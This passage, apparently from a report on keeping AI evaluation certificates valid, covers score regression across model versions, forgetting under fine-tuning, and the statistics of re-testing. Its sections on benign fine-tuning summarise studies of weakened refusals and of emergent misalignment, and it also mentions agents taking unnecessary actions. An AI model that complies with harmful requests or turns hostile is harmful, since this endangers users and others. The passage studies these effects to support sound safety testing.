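Rankings carried over no better. The top-scoring model line changed in nine of ten cases, compared with the 75% expected if four lines were reshuffled at random. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other, averaged −0.10, indistinguishable from zero. With only four lines to rank, the audit could have missed a moderate tendency for high-scoring lines to keep scoring high, but it offers no support for choosing a new model because its predecessor ranked first.

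The exact figures may not apply to other models or test setups. The models had at most 12 billion parameters and ran at four bits per weight, and four of the five benchmarks were in non-standard forms. Fan and colleagues also limited answers to 64 tokens, which may have cut off models that wrote more before choosing an option. However, changes in model size don't explain the drift, because it was still 7.68 points among the five transitions that kept the size constant.

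### Lost tasks in recent upgrades

Skill scores rise more consistently after an upgrade, but the new version still fails some tasks that the old one solved. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examined five updates of small open models on six benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but all 30 included such failures. They made up between 2.6% and 55.2% of the tasks the old version had solved, and about 10 to 25% on the two coding benchmarks. Gemma 2 scored 15 points higher than Gemma 1.1 on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, yet it failed 24 of the 186 exercises that Gemma 1.1 had solved.

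Sheng and Lu ran each task once per model, which can make a task look lost when the model was just unlucky, or hide a real decline. To address this, Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked two pairs of models 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each. From Llama 3 to 3.1, the score rose by 1.6 points, with 11.0% of questions reliably better and 10.3% reliably worse. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, it rose by 2.8 points, with 15.3% better and 12.7% worse, although chance could produce that many worse questions for Qwen. Llama declined in physics and Qwen in law, so the subject that declines in one family doesn't help predict which will decline in another.

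The most precise measurements are in Xu and Wu's *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026). They put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate changed by at least 20 points and the change was statistically significant after a correction for testing many questions.

| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in score | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
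|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
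| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

When Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels a thousand times, the same procedure almost never found a reliable change, so noise doesn't explain these figures. They chose benchmarks on which the models still had room to improve or decline, so the shares would be smaller on easier work, where every version nearly always succeeds.

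The drop in the instruction-following score came almost entirely from formatting. Under a looser grading rule that allowed surface formatting differences, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 0.04 points below GPT-5.5. As with GPT-4's code in 2023, the loss matters mainly to customers whose software needs the exact format.

When Xu and Wu picked one run per model at random, 175 questions across all their comparisons looked lost, but only 87 of those were reliably worse over 50 runs. M's successor might likewise repair some of the 18 multi-file bugs it lost if it tried again. The split of 18 losses to 4 gains is still good evidence of a decline, because chance should produce about as many gains as losses when the underlying rates are equal.

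Losses can also be concentrated in one kind of work. *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, by thezvi, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 improved on Opus 4.6 on a range of benchmarks, but its score on a test of retrieving information from very long texts fell from 91.9% to 59.2%. Thezvi attributes the earlier score to a very large thinking budget that the new model doesn't support. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* reports that two GPT-5.6 models beat GPT-5.5 on most public tests of agents but did worse on 711 of Toloka's private business workflows. Many of the failures involved unnecessary actions, such as creating duplicate records. Toloka sells evaluation services, and outsiders can't check its private workflows.

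*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports more reassuring results for emotional-support conversations, where most model families improved steadily. The exception was GPT-5, which was much worse than GPT-4.1 at holding back unwanted advice, a drop that was not visible in the overall score. GPT-5.4 reversed most of that drop.

A very large improvement in the overall score leaves less room for losses on individual questions but doesn't rule them out. In *AI is ready, but are the students. From answer-making to sense-making* (2026), GPT-5 averaged 84% on a 26-question physics test about graphs, against 43% for GPT-4. On one question, however, the success rate fell from 81.6% with GPT-4 to 40% with GPT-5, apparently because GPT-5 misread the graphs offered as answers.

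Small updates can preserve much more. With Yu and colleagues' direct prompt, moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini lost 28.0% of all the judgements in the test, while moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash lost only 2.3%. But the bias Facchini measured rose by about half between the same two Gemini models, so stability on one task family doesn't establish that other task families are stable too.

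A customer who goes back to an older, cheaper version also loses whatever the upgrade gained. Compared with Llama 3, Llama 3.1 gained 21.8% of the relevance judgements and lost 6.7%, so switching back would recover the 6.7% but lose the 21.8%.

A router could avoid some losses if it knew in advance which tasks the new version would fail. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs, including the new model's confidence in its answer and how much the update had changed its word probabilities. None worked best for every task and update. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model, which changed accuracy by −0.3, 0.0 and +1.8 points in three trials. The gains were limited because the old model failed some requests that the new one would have handled.

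### What a successor may inherit

An old score may therefore serve as a prior expectation for the successor, meaning an estimate held before testing and revised afterwards. M's 78% is a reasonable starting point for guessing how its successor will do, but it cannot serve as the successor's certificate, because nobody can attest to the successor's score until a laboratory tests that model.

Each stratum should have its own expected range, wider than the interval on the old certificate. The six changes in Xu and Wu's table have a typical size (root mean square) of 4 points. If M's strata move by about as much between versions, the standard error for multi-file repairs grows from 3.9 points to √(3.9² + 4²), or 5.6, and the interval widens from 52–68% to 49–71%. For single-file repairs it widens from 86–94% to 81–99%. Only the new intervals contain the successor's actual rates, 51% for multi-file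 repairs and 97% for single-file repairs. Even the wider intervals would miss a drop like that of Opus 4.7 on long texts, so a relying party with a lot at stake should test the successor before switching.

An upgrade usually raises skill scores, which might justify starting the new version's estimate a little above the old score. The evidence for doing this in a single stratum is weak, since one third of the scores in Xu and Wu's table fell. A certificate of inability deserves less trust after an upgrade, since the new version may well be more skilled.

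Fan and colleagues would require a new test after any change to the model's weights, chat template, size, tuning recipe or way of splitting text into tokens. They exempt a release that merely republishes identical weights. The rule applies whether or not the provider renames the model.

Developers already carry results over. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* says the company generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro. This is compatible with the rule as long as readers can see which model produced each result. M's holder could similarly tell customers that M repaired 78% of the laboratory's bugs, with the date and both strata, and mark the successor as untested.

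## Fine-tuning: which scores survive further training

Customers can also make new versions of a model themselves. Suppose a bank trains M further on 20,000 examples of its own code, so that M's repairs follow the bank's programming style. Nobody has tested the resulting weights, so M's certificate doesn't cover the tuned model, just as it doesn't cover M's successor. The old scores will still be a fair guess for some skills that the training data didn't touch, but the bank can't know which ones without testing, because training on one task changes weights that other tasks also use.

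### How training on one task changes another

Fine-tuning proceeds in small steps, each of which should lower the model's loss, a measure of its error, on the new examples. The gradient of the loss, g(new), is the direction that would raise it fastest, so each step moves the weights the opposite way, by an amount that depends on the learning rate η. If g(old) is the gradient for some other skill, one step changes the loss on that skill by approximately

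−η × (g(old) · g(new))

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product in brackets is positive, so the step lowers both losses and the old skill improves although nobody trained it. If the gradients are at right angles, the product is zero and the old skill stays the same. If they point in opposing directions, the product is negative and the old skill gets worse. Ordinary fine-tuning never calculates g(old), so nothing prevents a step that damages another skill. The bank's training could improve M's repairs elsewhere, leave its translations unchanged and damage its database queries.

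The formula describes a single small step. The gradients change over thousands of steps, so measuring them once on M is not enough to calculate the final scores.

Spare capacity may matter too. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) suggests that a small model trained on a very large dataset may have no room for new information without overwriting the old. It also reports that replay, which mixes earlier training data into the new data, greatly reduces forgetting. Replay works because each training step must then lower the loss on old examples too. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes using replay to train Jupiter-N, a model derived from the open Nemotron 3 Super, by mixing in some of the parent's original data and some answers the parent had generated. Customers without access to the parent's data can still use answers generated by the parent.

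As in the dispute over GPT-4, a lower score may reflect changed behaviour rather than a lost skill. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was tuned to estimate nutrients from meal descriptions and replied to "Hello, world!" with a quantity of carbohydrate. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025), models specialised for code answered a question about a US president and then went on to write a program. Adding a few examples to the prompt reduced this problem.

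### What fine-tuned models gained and lost

Tang and colleagues compared 19 fine-tuned models with their parent models. Sixteen of the fine-tuned models were popular downloads specialised for mathematics or coding, and the researchers trained the other three, specialised for nutrition, themselves. The scores are averages over the models in each group.

| Trained for | Test | Parent | Fine-tuned |
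|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Competition problems (AIME 2024) | 11.3% | 56.0% |
| Mathematics | Following instructions | 71.3% | 52.7% |
| Coding | Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 20.1% | 55.5% |
| Coding | Following instructions | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| Coding | Questions in a conversation | 95.9% | 62.2% |
| Coding | Planning | 77.0% | 65.9% |
| Nutrition | Noticing that a request isn't about food | 98.8% | 22.6% |
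| Nutrition | Replying in the user's language | 77.3% | 1.9% |

After fine-tuning, scores for general abilities fell by 33.2 points on average. One coding model lost 73.4 points on the conversation test, so a router that used the parent model's score would have been wrong about most conversation requests.

Losses can be smaller. Harmon and colleagues examined almost 30 combinations of model and training, mostly developers' own releases, and counted the individual questions lost and gained. They generally found low to moderate forgetting, with the largest losses on questions about culture and factual knowledge, and often large gains in mathematics and logic. They note that most earlier research had reported much more forgetting. Their results may differ from those of Tang and colleagues partly because Tang and colleagues studied only narrow specialist models.

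Familiar benchmarks can miss the damage from fine-tuning. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven models with 4 to 80 billion parameters on 60,000 examples, half of them general material and the rest legal or medical. Relative to its scores before legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a standard knowledge test and 0.7% higher on instruction-following, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%. Larger models were not consistently less affected.

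### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them:

W(tuned) = W + s × A × B

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 table of numbers, A might be 4,096 by 16 and B 16 by 4,096; s is a fixed scaling factor. LoRA then trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8%. The shared dimension, here 16, is the rank, and a higher rank allows more complicated changes.

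*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes et al., 2024) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on Llama-2-7B. After training on 20 billion tokens of Python, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of the programming problems in HumanEval and averaged 54.5% on three tests of common sense and school science. The model trained using LoRA with rank 256 solved 22.4% and averaged 61.7%. After training on about 110,000 programming questions with answers, the average on those three tests was 41.4% with full fine-tuning and 50.9% with LoRA at rank 64. After training on mathematics questions, the averages were nearly equal, at 55.9% with full fine-tuning and 56.7% with LoRA at rank 256.

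*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both fitted the new task equally well, which suggests that it doesn't forget less only because it learns less. But at high learning rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also found severe forgetting with standard LoRA in models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the forgetting was apparently worse in larger models.

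The largest contrast comes from a much smaller model. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a text classifier from before the chatbot era, on several tasks in turn. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA, but full fine-tuning finished with the higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%.

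How much a model forgets also depends on the kind of adapter. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on 20,000 examples per task with six adapter methods, and ran a similar comparison on an image generator. Plain LoRA limited forgetting most consistently, while a variant called PiSSA often caused more. They also reviewed 64 articles that proposed adapter methods and found that only nine documented repeated training runs of both the new method and its main rival and reported the resulting uncertainty. Many published rankings of these methods may therefore partly reflect chance variation in a single run.

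A LoRA adapter is often a separate file, so the hash of M's original weights still matches the certificate even while the bank is using the tuned model. Anyone checking the hash therefore has to check for an adapter too. But the bank can switch the adapter off to get back exactly the weights that the laboratory tested.

### Reinforcement learning and the dispute over forgetting

Most of the fine-tuning described so far is supervised, meaning the model learns to imitate answers that someone else supplies. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

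Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions or the use of tools. With reinforcement learning, scores on earlier abilities stayed nearly flat as the new skill improved. With supervised training, similar gains came with substantial forgetting. The researchers explain this by how far each method moves the model's answers, which they measure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model p and the tuned model q:

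KL = Σ p(y) × ln(p(y) / q(y))

The sum runs over possible answers y to a prompt from the new task and is then averaged over prompts. Suppose M begins a repair in one of two ways, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. If tuning changes these to 70% and 30%, the divergence is about 0.02. If it changes them to 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.31. Reinforcement learning reweights answers that the model already gives, so it tends to find a solution close to the original model. Supervised training pulls the model towards the answers in the dataset, even when they are very different from its own.

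To test this explanation, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small problem where they could calculate the correct answers closest to the original model's. Supervised training on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with four Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They found supervised training could also reduce forgetting substantially if it used the model's own answers, regenerated at the start of each pass through the data.

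In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (November 2026), Joshi, Srebro and Malach argued that these comparisons had made supervised training look worse than it is. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions under many settings and measured nine abilities the model already had. The setting with the highest chemistry score gained 36.8 points in chemistry and lost 8.5 points on the earlier abilities. Another setting gained 34.6 points and lost only 1.4. Choosing by chemistry score alone would therefore mean losing about 7 more points on the earlier abilities to gain about 2 more in chemistry.

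Chen, Razin and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but it couldn't match the gain in the new skill even with more passes through the data. Joshi and colleagues combined a lower rate with smaller batches, which meant more training steps in each pass. In one of the earlier study's settings, this matched the gain from reinforcement learning with essentially no loss.

Carefully chosen settings didn't always close the gap between training methods. On US bar exam questions, supervised training gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9, while a method that trains on the model's own answers gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. The choice of method can therefore matter, but a relying party can learn little from the label "supervised" or "reinforcement learning" unless the developer also says how it chose the settings.

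Reinforcement learning can also seriously damage a model's existing skills. *CFA* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained versions of Qwen3-VL, which handles images and text, on one subject at a time. After training on questions from medical books, the smallest version answered 99.8% of them correctly but lost 67.4% of its original score on a test of counting objects. Such losses barely affected the average across the ten general tests, because scores in science and reasoning rose. Text-only models in the same study forgot far less.

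Long training can also erase skills learned earlier in the same run. The prompts that give reinforcement learning a useful signal change as the model changes, and *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) shows that this shift can overwrite solved tasks even when the dataset stays the same.

### Weakened refusals after harmless training

A safety certificate might record that M refuses nearly all harmful requests. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning can weaken such refusals even if the training data are harmless. The largest recent replication is by Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using 1,600 ordinary examples for each LoRA run. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 points in 84 of the versions.

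| Model | Before | After LoRA, where refusals weakened | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34 to 59% | 54 to 84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23 to 34% | 41 to 71% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46 to 92% | Not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13 to 22% | Not tested |

The type of data made a large difference. Among the seven main models, two sets of general instructions weakened refusals in 39 of 42 LoRA runs, and a set of coding instructions did so in 15 of 21. The bank's training data would resemble the coding set. Medical exam questions and school mathematics problems mostly had little effect, but a developer can't assume that mathematics data are safe. The mathematics problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses after training on the same problems, including in Llama-3.1-8B, which kept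 refusing in Cao and colleagues' runs. The two studies used different training recipes and safety tests, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

Cao and colleagues trained each combination of model, data and settings with three random seeds, which control chance elements of training such as the order of examples. Compliance differed between seeds by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. A safety result therefore applies only to the weights from one run, and the bank needs to test again each time it repeats the training.

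The tuned models still recognised harmful requests. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal activity, then applied it unchanged to the tuned versions. At the end of the request, it separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 tuned models. Just before the answer began, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in models whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in the others. The classifier can detect that information is present but not whether the model uses it. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that the models simply forgot which requests were harmful. A test of whether M can identify harmful requests therefore can't replace a test of whether M refuses them.

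### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can do more than weaken refusals. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes later research that found the effect across model families, sizes and training methods, including LoRA adapters of rank 1, the smallest possible.

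Researchers still disagree about how stable the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found that it depended heavily on apparently minor properties of the data. A difference in the length of the training answers was most of the reason a handful of good examples seemed to correct the misaligned models almost at once. With the lengths evened out, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

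*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that some test questions brought out much more misalignment than others after fine-tuning, so a tester who asks only a few could miss the problem. It also found that a model's internal activity on a question before tuning could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour and compares each narrowly trained model with one trained on similar but harmless data. The comparison helps a tester distinguish misalignment from a general loss of coherence, which also produces strange answers.

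### When fine-tuning adds an ability

Fine-tuning can also invalidate a certificate of inability, by making a model better than its certificate says. The models that Tang and colleagues fine-tuned for mathematics had solved 11.3% of the AIME problems before training, so a tester might reasonably have certified that they couldn't do competition mathematics reliably. After training, they solved 56.0%. Such training may teach something new, or it may bring out an ability that the original model had but seldom showed. Harmon and colleagues think better elicitation explains many of the gains they measured. Either way, the certificate is out of date, because the system can now do what the issuer said it could not.

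Weakening a model's refusals has the same effect if the issuer recorded an inability because the model declined to answer. Anyone with a copy of an open model can train it further, so the stated limits of an inability claim should include whether the tester tried fine-tuning and, if so, with how much data and computing power.

A closed model can gain an ability from someone else's fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues gave Gemini 3.5 Flash the answers from a small fine-tuned nutrition model as context, without changing Gemini's weights. Gemini's average error in estimating nutrients fell from 17.44 to 14.08, lower than either model achieved alone. A certificate stating that Gemini couldn't reach that accuracy would still be correct for Gemini alone, but not for the two models used together.

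### Whether anyone can predict the losses

Testing would take less work if a simple measurement could identify the scores that had changed. The distance between the old and new weights is an obvious candidate, because anyone with both sets of weights can calculate it without running a test. Shenfeld and colleagues compared several candidates on a small problem, in which a network first learned to recognise clothing and then learned to tell odd digits from even ones. They compared the candidates by R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve explains.

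| Measurement | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task, original to tuned | 0.96 |
| Total variation, another distance between answers | 0.80 |
| Change in internal activity | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Change in weights, by three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |

Weight distance was no better at predicting forgetting in larger models. Joshi and colleagues measured it in three ways during training and saw no noticeable difference between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that didn't. Li and colleagues found that adapters preserving the geometry of the original weights more closely did not reliably preserve more ability. In a small experiment similar to Shenfeld's, Kumar and colleagues tried 12 ways of restricting or reshaping how the weights moved. With the best of these, the network's accuracy on clothing still fell from 88.7% before the new training to only about half. Restricting changes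 in the network's outputs kept accuracy at 86.4%.

KL divergence is the best of these predictors, but it has worked less well beyond the small problem. In Shenfeld and colleagues' language models, its R² was only 0.71. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that forgetting increased with divergence on one dataset but often decreased with it on another. The paper had only six results for each combination of model and task, so this is weak evidence against the rule.

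*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) reports another exception. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, reinforcement learning after supervised training produced a larger divergence than supervised training alone, yet it retained more of the earlier abilities. After two passes through the data, it had also preserved 72.5% of the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) on which the original model had relied, compared with 59.0% for supervised training alone. The share of heads preserved might be able to replace KL divergence, but the evidence comes from a single model.

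The amount of training is a poor guide too. Within one run, forgetting tends to grow as training continues, but across runs, the type of data and the settings can matter more. In Biderman and colleagues' study, training on 73 million tokens of programming questions (at most about 1.2 billion counting repeats) caused more forgetting than training on 20 billion tokens of raw Python. Joshi and colleagues trained two chemistry models on the same examples the same number of times, and one lost six times as much as the other. In the runs where Cao and colleagues found weakened refusals, harmful compliance had typically risen by 9 points after only 200 examples. The bank therefore can't exempt a training run just for being short.

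Even a perfect prediction of average forgetting wouldn't answer the bank's question. Kumar and colleagues' averages stayed flat while object counting collapsed, so a certificate for object counting would have failed. Developers can use a measurement of distance to choose among training runs, but not to identify which certificates have failed.

### What to test again

The bank needs new test results for the family it trained for, the other families for which M has certificates, and safety. It may also take on legal duties by modifying M.

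The laboratory should rerun the full target family, all 400 Python bugs in both strata, under the harness the bank will use. If any of those bugs or their fixes appeared among the 20,000 training examples, the laboratory has to replace them. The new counts go on a new certificate that names M as the base model.

For every other certified family, the bank can re-run a random sample of the original tasks to check for a fall in the score. Suppose M also has a certificate for database queries, with 320 of 400 correct (80%), and after the bank's training it fails 13% of such tasks that it used to pass and passes 3% that it used to fail. By the usual approximation for paired results, about 100 tasks give an 80% chance of detecting that 10-point fall in a one-sided test at the 5% level. For the same chance of detecting a 5-point fall, with 8% lost and 3% gained, the bank would need about 270. With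 ten families, there is a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, but a false alarm leads only to a full re-test of that family.

A sample that raises no alarm gives a usable estimate of the tuned model's score, but it doesn't restore the old certificate. If the tuned model fails 6 of 100 sampled queries that M got right and answers 3 that M got wrong, the best estimate is M's 80% minus 3 points, or 77%, with a standard error of about 3.3 points. Without M's earlier results, the bank would need about 160 new queries to get the same precision.

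Joshi and colleagues found that three of their nine abilities (general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests) were enough to choose the same training settings as the full set on all three tasks they trained for, probably because an excessive learning rate damages many abilities together. Those three scores can't replace the full set in a certificate, which needs a score for each family. Thede and colleagues, who trained every model with fixed settings, found little redundancy among their measures.

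The samples should also keep the original format. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, most of the forgetting appeared when models had to write code, solve problems or follow instructions, while multiple-choice scores stayed comparatively stable. A multiple-choice quiz about databases could therefore miss a decline in the quality of the queries M writes.

The safety tests should include harmful requests and a broad set of open questions unrelated to the training data. The bank should run them on the final weights from each training run. If the tuned model complies with none of 100 randomly chosen harmful requests, the bank can be 95% confident that the model's true compliance rate for such requests is below about 3%. The bank should also give the same requests to the original model, since some models, such as Ministral-8B, complied with many such requests before any further training.

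The bank can avoid most of this testing if it uses the tuned model only for Python repairs and sends everything else to the original M. It then needs only the full test of the target family and the safety tests. M's other certificates still apply because M handles all the other requests. With a LoRA adapter, the bank can run both models on one set of machines by switching the adapter on for repairs and off for everything else.

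## Telling a real change from noise and from a worn-out test

Suppose the laboratory gives M the same 400 bugs again in December, and M repairs 300 of them instead of 312. Its score has fallen from 78% to 75%. Before concluding that M has got worse, the laboratory has to rule out bad luck and a change in the test since March.

### How much a score moves when nothing has changed

The simplest way to measure noise is to run the same test several times on one day, when any difference between the runs is almost certainly noise. Arnob (2026), in *LLM regression testing*, gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the same 150 school mathematics problems ten times, with the same prompt, settings and host. The scores ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%. Of the 45 pairs of runs, 10 (22%) differed by at least three points, and anyone who treated a gap of that size as a real change would have been wrong each time.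 A paired test, which compares two runs problem by problem, flagged none of the 45 pairs as a real change.

Arnob set the temperature to 0.7, which leaves some randomness in the model's word choice. At temperature 0 a model should always pick the most probable token, yet the answer to one problem still changed across five runs. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, trace such changes to rounding, which depends on the order in which a chip adds numbers and can decide a near-tie between tokens. They re-ran a Llama model on about 25,000 questions, changing either nothing or only the software or chips. Between 1.3 and 2.8% of its answers switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The switches nearly cancelled out, so the overall score moved by at most 0.14 points.

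Lowering the temperature is a poor way to get rid of noise because, as Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, it changes the model's behaviour. Suppose a model gets one true-or-false question right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At temperature 0 it always gets the first right and the second wrong. The score stops varying between runs, but it depends more on which questions the tester happened to choose.

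Repeated runs on the same problems also show only part of the uncertainty in a score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), like *Beyond Gain*, separates noise in a model's answers from noise in the choice of tasks. Arnob's ten runs all used the same 150 problems, so their standard deviation of about 1.7 points reflects only the noise in the answers. The ordinary formula for a score of 84% on 150 problems gives a standard error of 3.0 points, which is larger because it also includes noise from the choice of problems.

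The laboratory has to allow for both kinds of noise, because the certificate covers a whole task family and a change in M may affect some bugs much more than others. A tester who cared only about M's success on these 400 bugs could ignore the noise from choosing tasks.

### How many tasks a re-test needs

The laboratory should decide before the re-test how small a fall it wants to catch. Say it wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 78% to 74%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. If it compares two separate samples of bugs, each sample needs

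n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′)] / (p − p′)²

where p and p′ are the old and new success rates, z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% false-alarm rate and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detection. The first factor is 7.85 and the square bracket is 0.364, so n is 7.85 × 0.364 / 0.04², or about 1,786 bugs in each run.

M's March run used only 400 bugs, and if M has changed since then, nobody can add more to that run. The March score has a standard error of 2.1 points, so even with unlimited new bugs in December, a re-test can't reliably detect a fall of less than about 5.8 points (2.8 × 2.1).

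Using the same bugs again reduces the number sharply. With lost and gained tasks counted as shares of the total, the paired version is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (lost + gained) / (lost − gained)²

If M loses 7% and gains 3%, its score falls by the same four points, and n is 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.04², or about 490. Both formulas are special cases of Miller's. The laboratory's 400 bugs are enough to detect a fall of about 4.4 points.

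Kübler and colleagues recommend a one-sided version of McNemar's test, which checks only for a fall in the score. That lowers z₁ to 1.64 and the requirement to about 390 bugs, which M's laboratory can just meet. But this version can't detect a rise, which is what would invalidate a certificate of inability.

The number of tasks that change outcome matters as much as the size of the fall. M's net loss of 12 repairs in December could consist of 16 losses and 4 gains, or of 46 losses and 34 gains. If M hadn't changed, a split at least that uneven in the same direction would happen about 0.6% of the time in the first case and about 11% in the second. The laboratory therefore can't judge the fall from 78% to 75% until it has compared the results bug by bug. If 20% of outcomes change instead of 10%, detecting a four-point fall takes about 980 bugs instead of 490.

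Repeating each task averages out the luck in individual answers. Wang calculates that two models scoring about 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant if the tester treats their results as separate samples. Pairing the results by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

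Arnob estimates that running the 150 mathematics problems five times would reduce the smallest detectable change from 8.15 to 3.6 points. Dividing by √5 gives the same figure, so the estimate leaves out differences between problems and applies only to those 150. For a claim about a wider set of problems, repeats help only up to a limit. In Miller's example, which has questions of every difficulty, two answers per question reduce the variance of a score by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. Both sides of the comparison need repeats, so the laboratory should run M several times when it issues the certificate and keep every result, because it may not be able to get that version again.

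All these formulas assume that the tasks are independent, but M's bugs aren't if many come from the same repository. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. A tester who ignored such grouping would plan for about a ninth of the tasks needed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, so treating the figures above as minimums is safer. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, calculates sample sizes, adjusts standard errors for groups and corrects for comparing many models or strata at once.

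### Repeated checks and false alarms

Someone who relies on a certificate will want to check it more than once, but repeated checks raise the risk of a false alarm. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, twelve independent monthly checks have a 46% chance of at least one. Testing the accumulated results after each new batch also raises the risk. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) compared an ordinary confidence bound with one designed for repeated use, both set to a 10% false-alarm rate. The ordinary bound stayed within 10% when the tester checked once, but soon exceeded it when the tester checked continuously.

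Sequential tests solve this problem, and one family of them works like a series of bets. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and works through the old bugs in random order. A bug whose outcome hasn't changed leaves the stake unchanged, a lost bug multiplies it by 1.4, and a gained bug multiplies it by 0.6. If M is unchanged, losses and gains are equally likely, so the average multiplier is 1 and the stake doesn't grow on average. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the tester looks and whenever they stop. Reaching 20 is therefore evidence of a decline at the 5% level. Nine losses in a row would be enough, since 1.4⁹ is 20.7.

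With 7% of bugs lost and 3% gained, the stake reaches 20 after just under 400 bugs on average, about as many as the one-sided fixed test needs. When the fall is larger, with 13% lost and 3% gained, the stake reaches 20 after about 110 bugs on average, and the tester can stop there instead of finishing the set.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, developed a more general test of this kind. One intended user is a regulator that has certified a model and can reach the deployed version only through its API. The test can compare scores for any behaviour, such as toxicity, and trains a small neural network to choose the bets. A tolerance setting shrinks the winnings at every step so that a small shift doesn't count.

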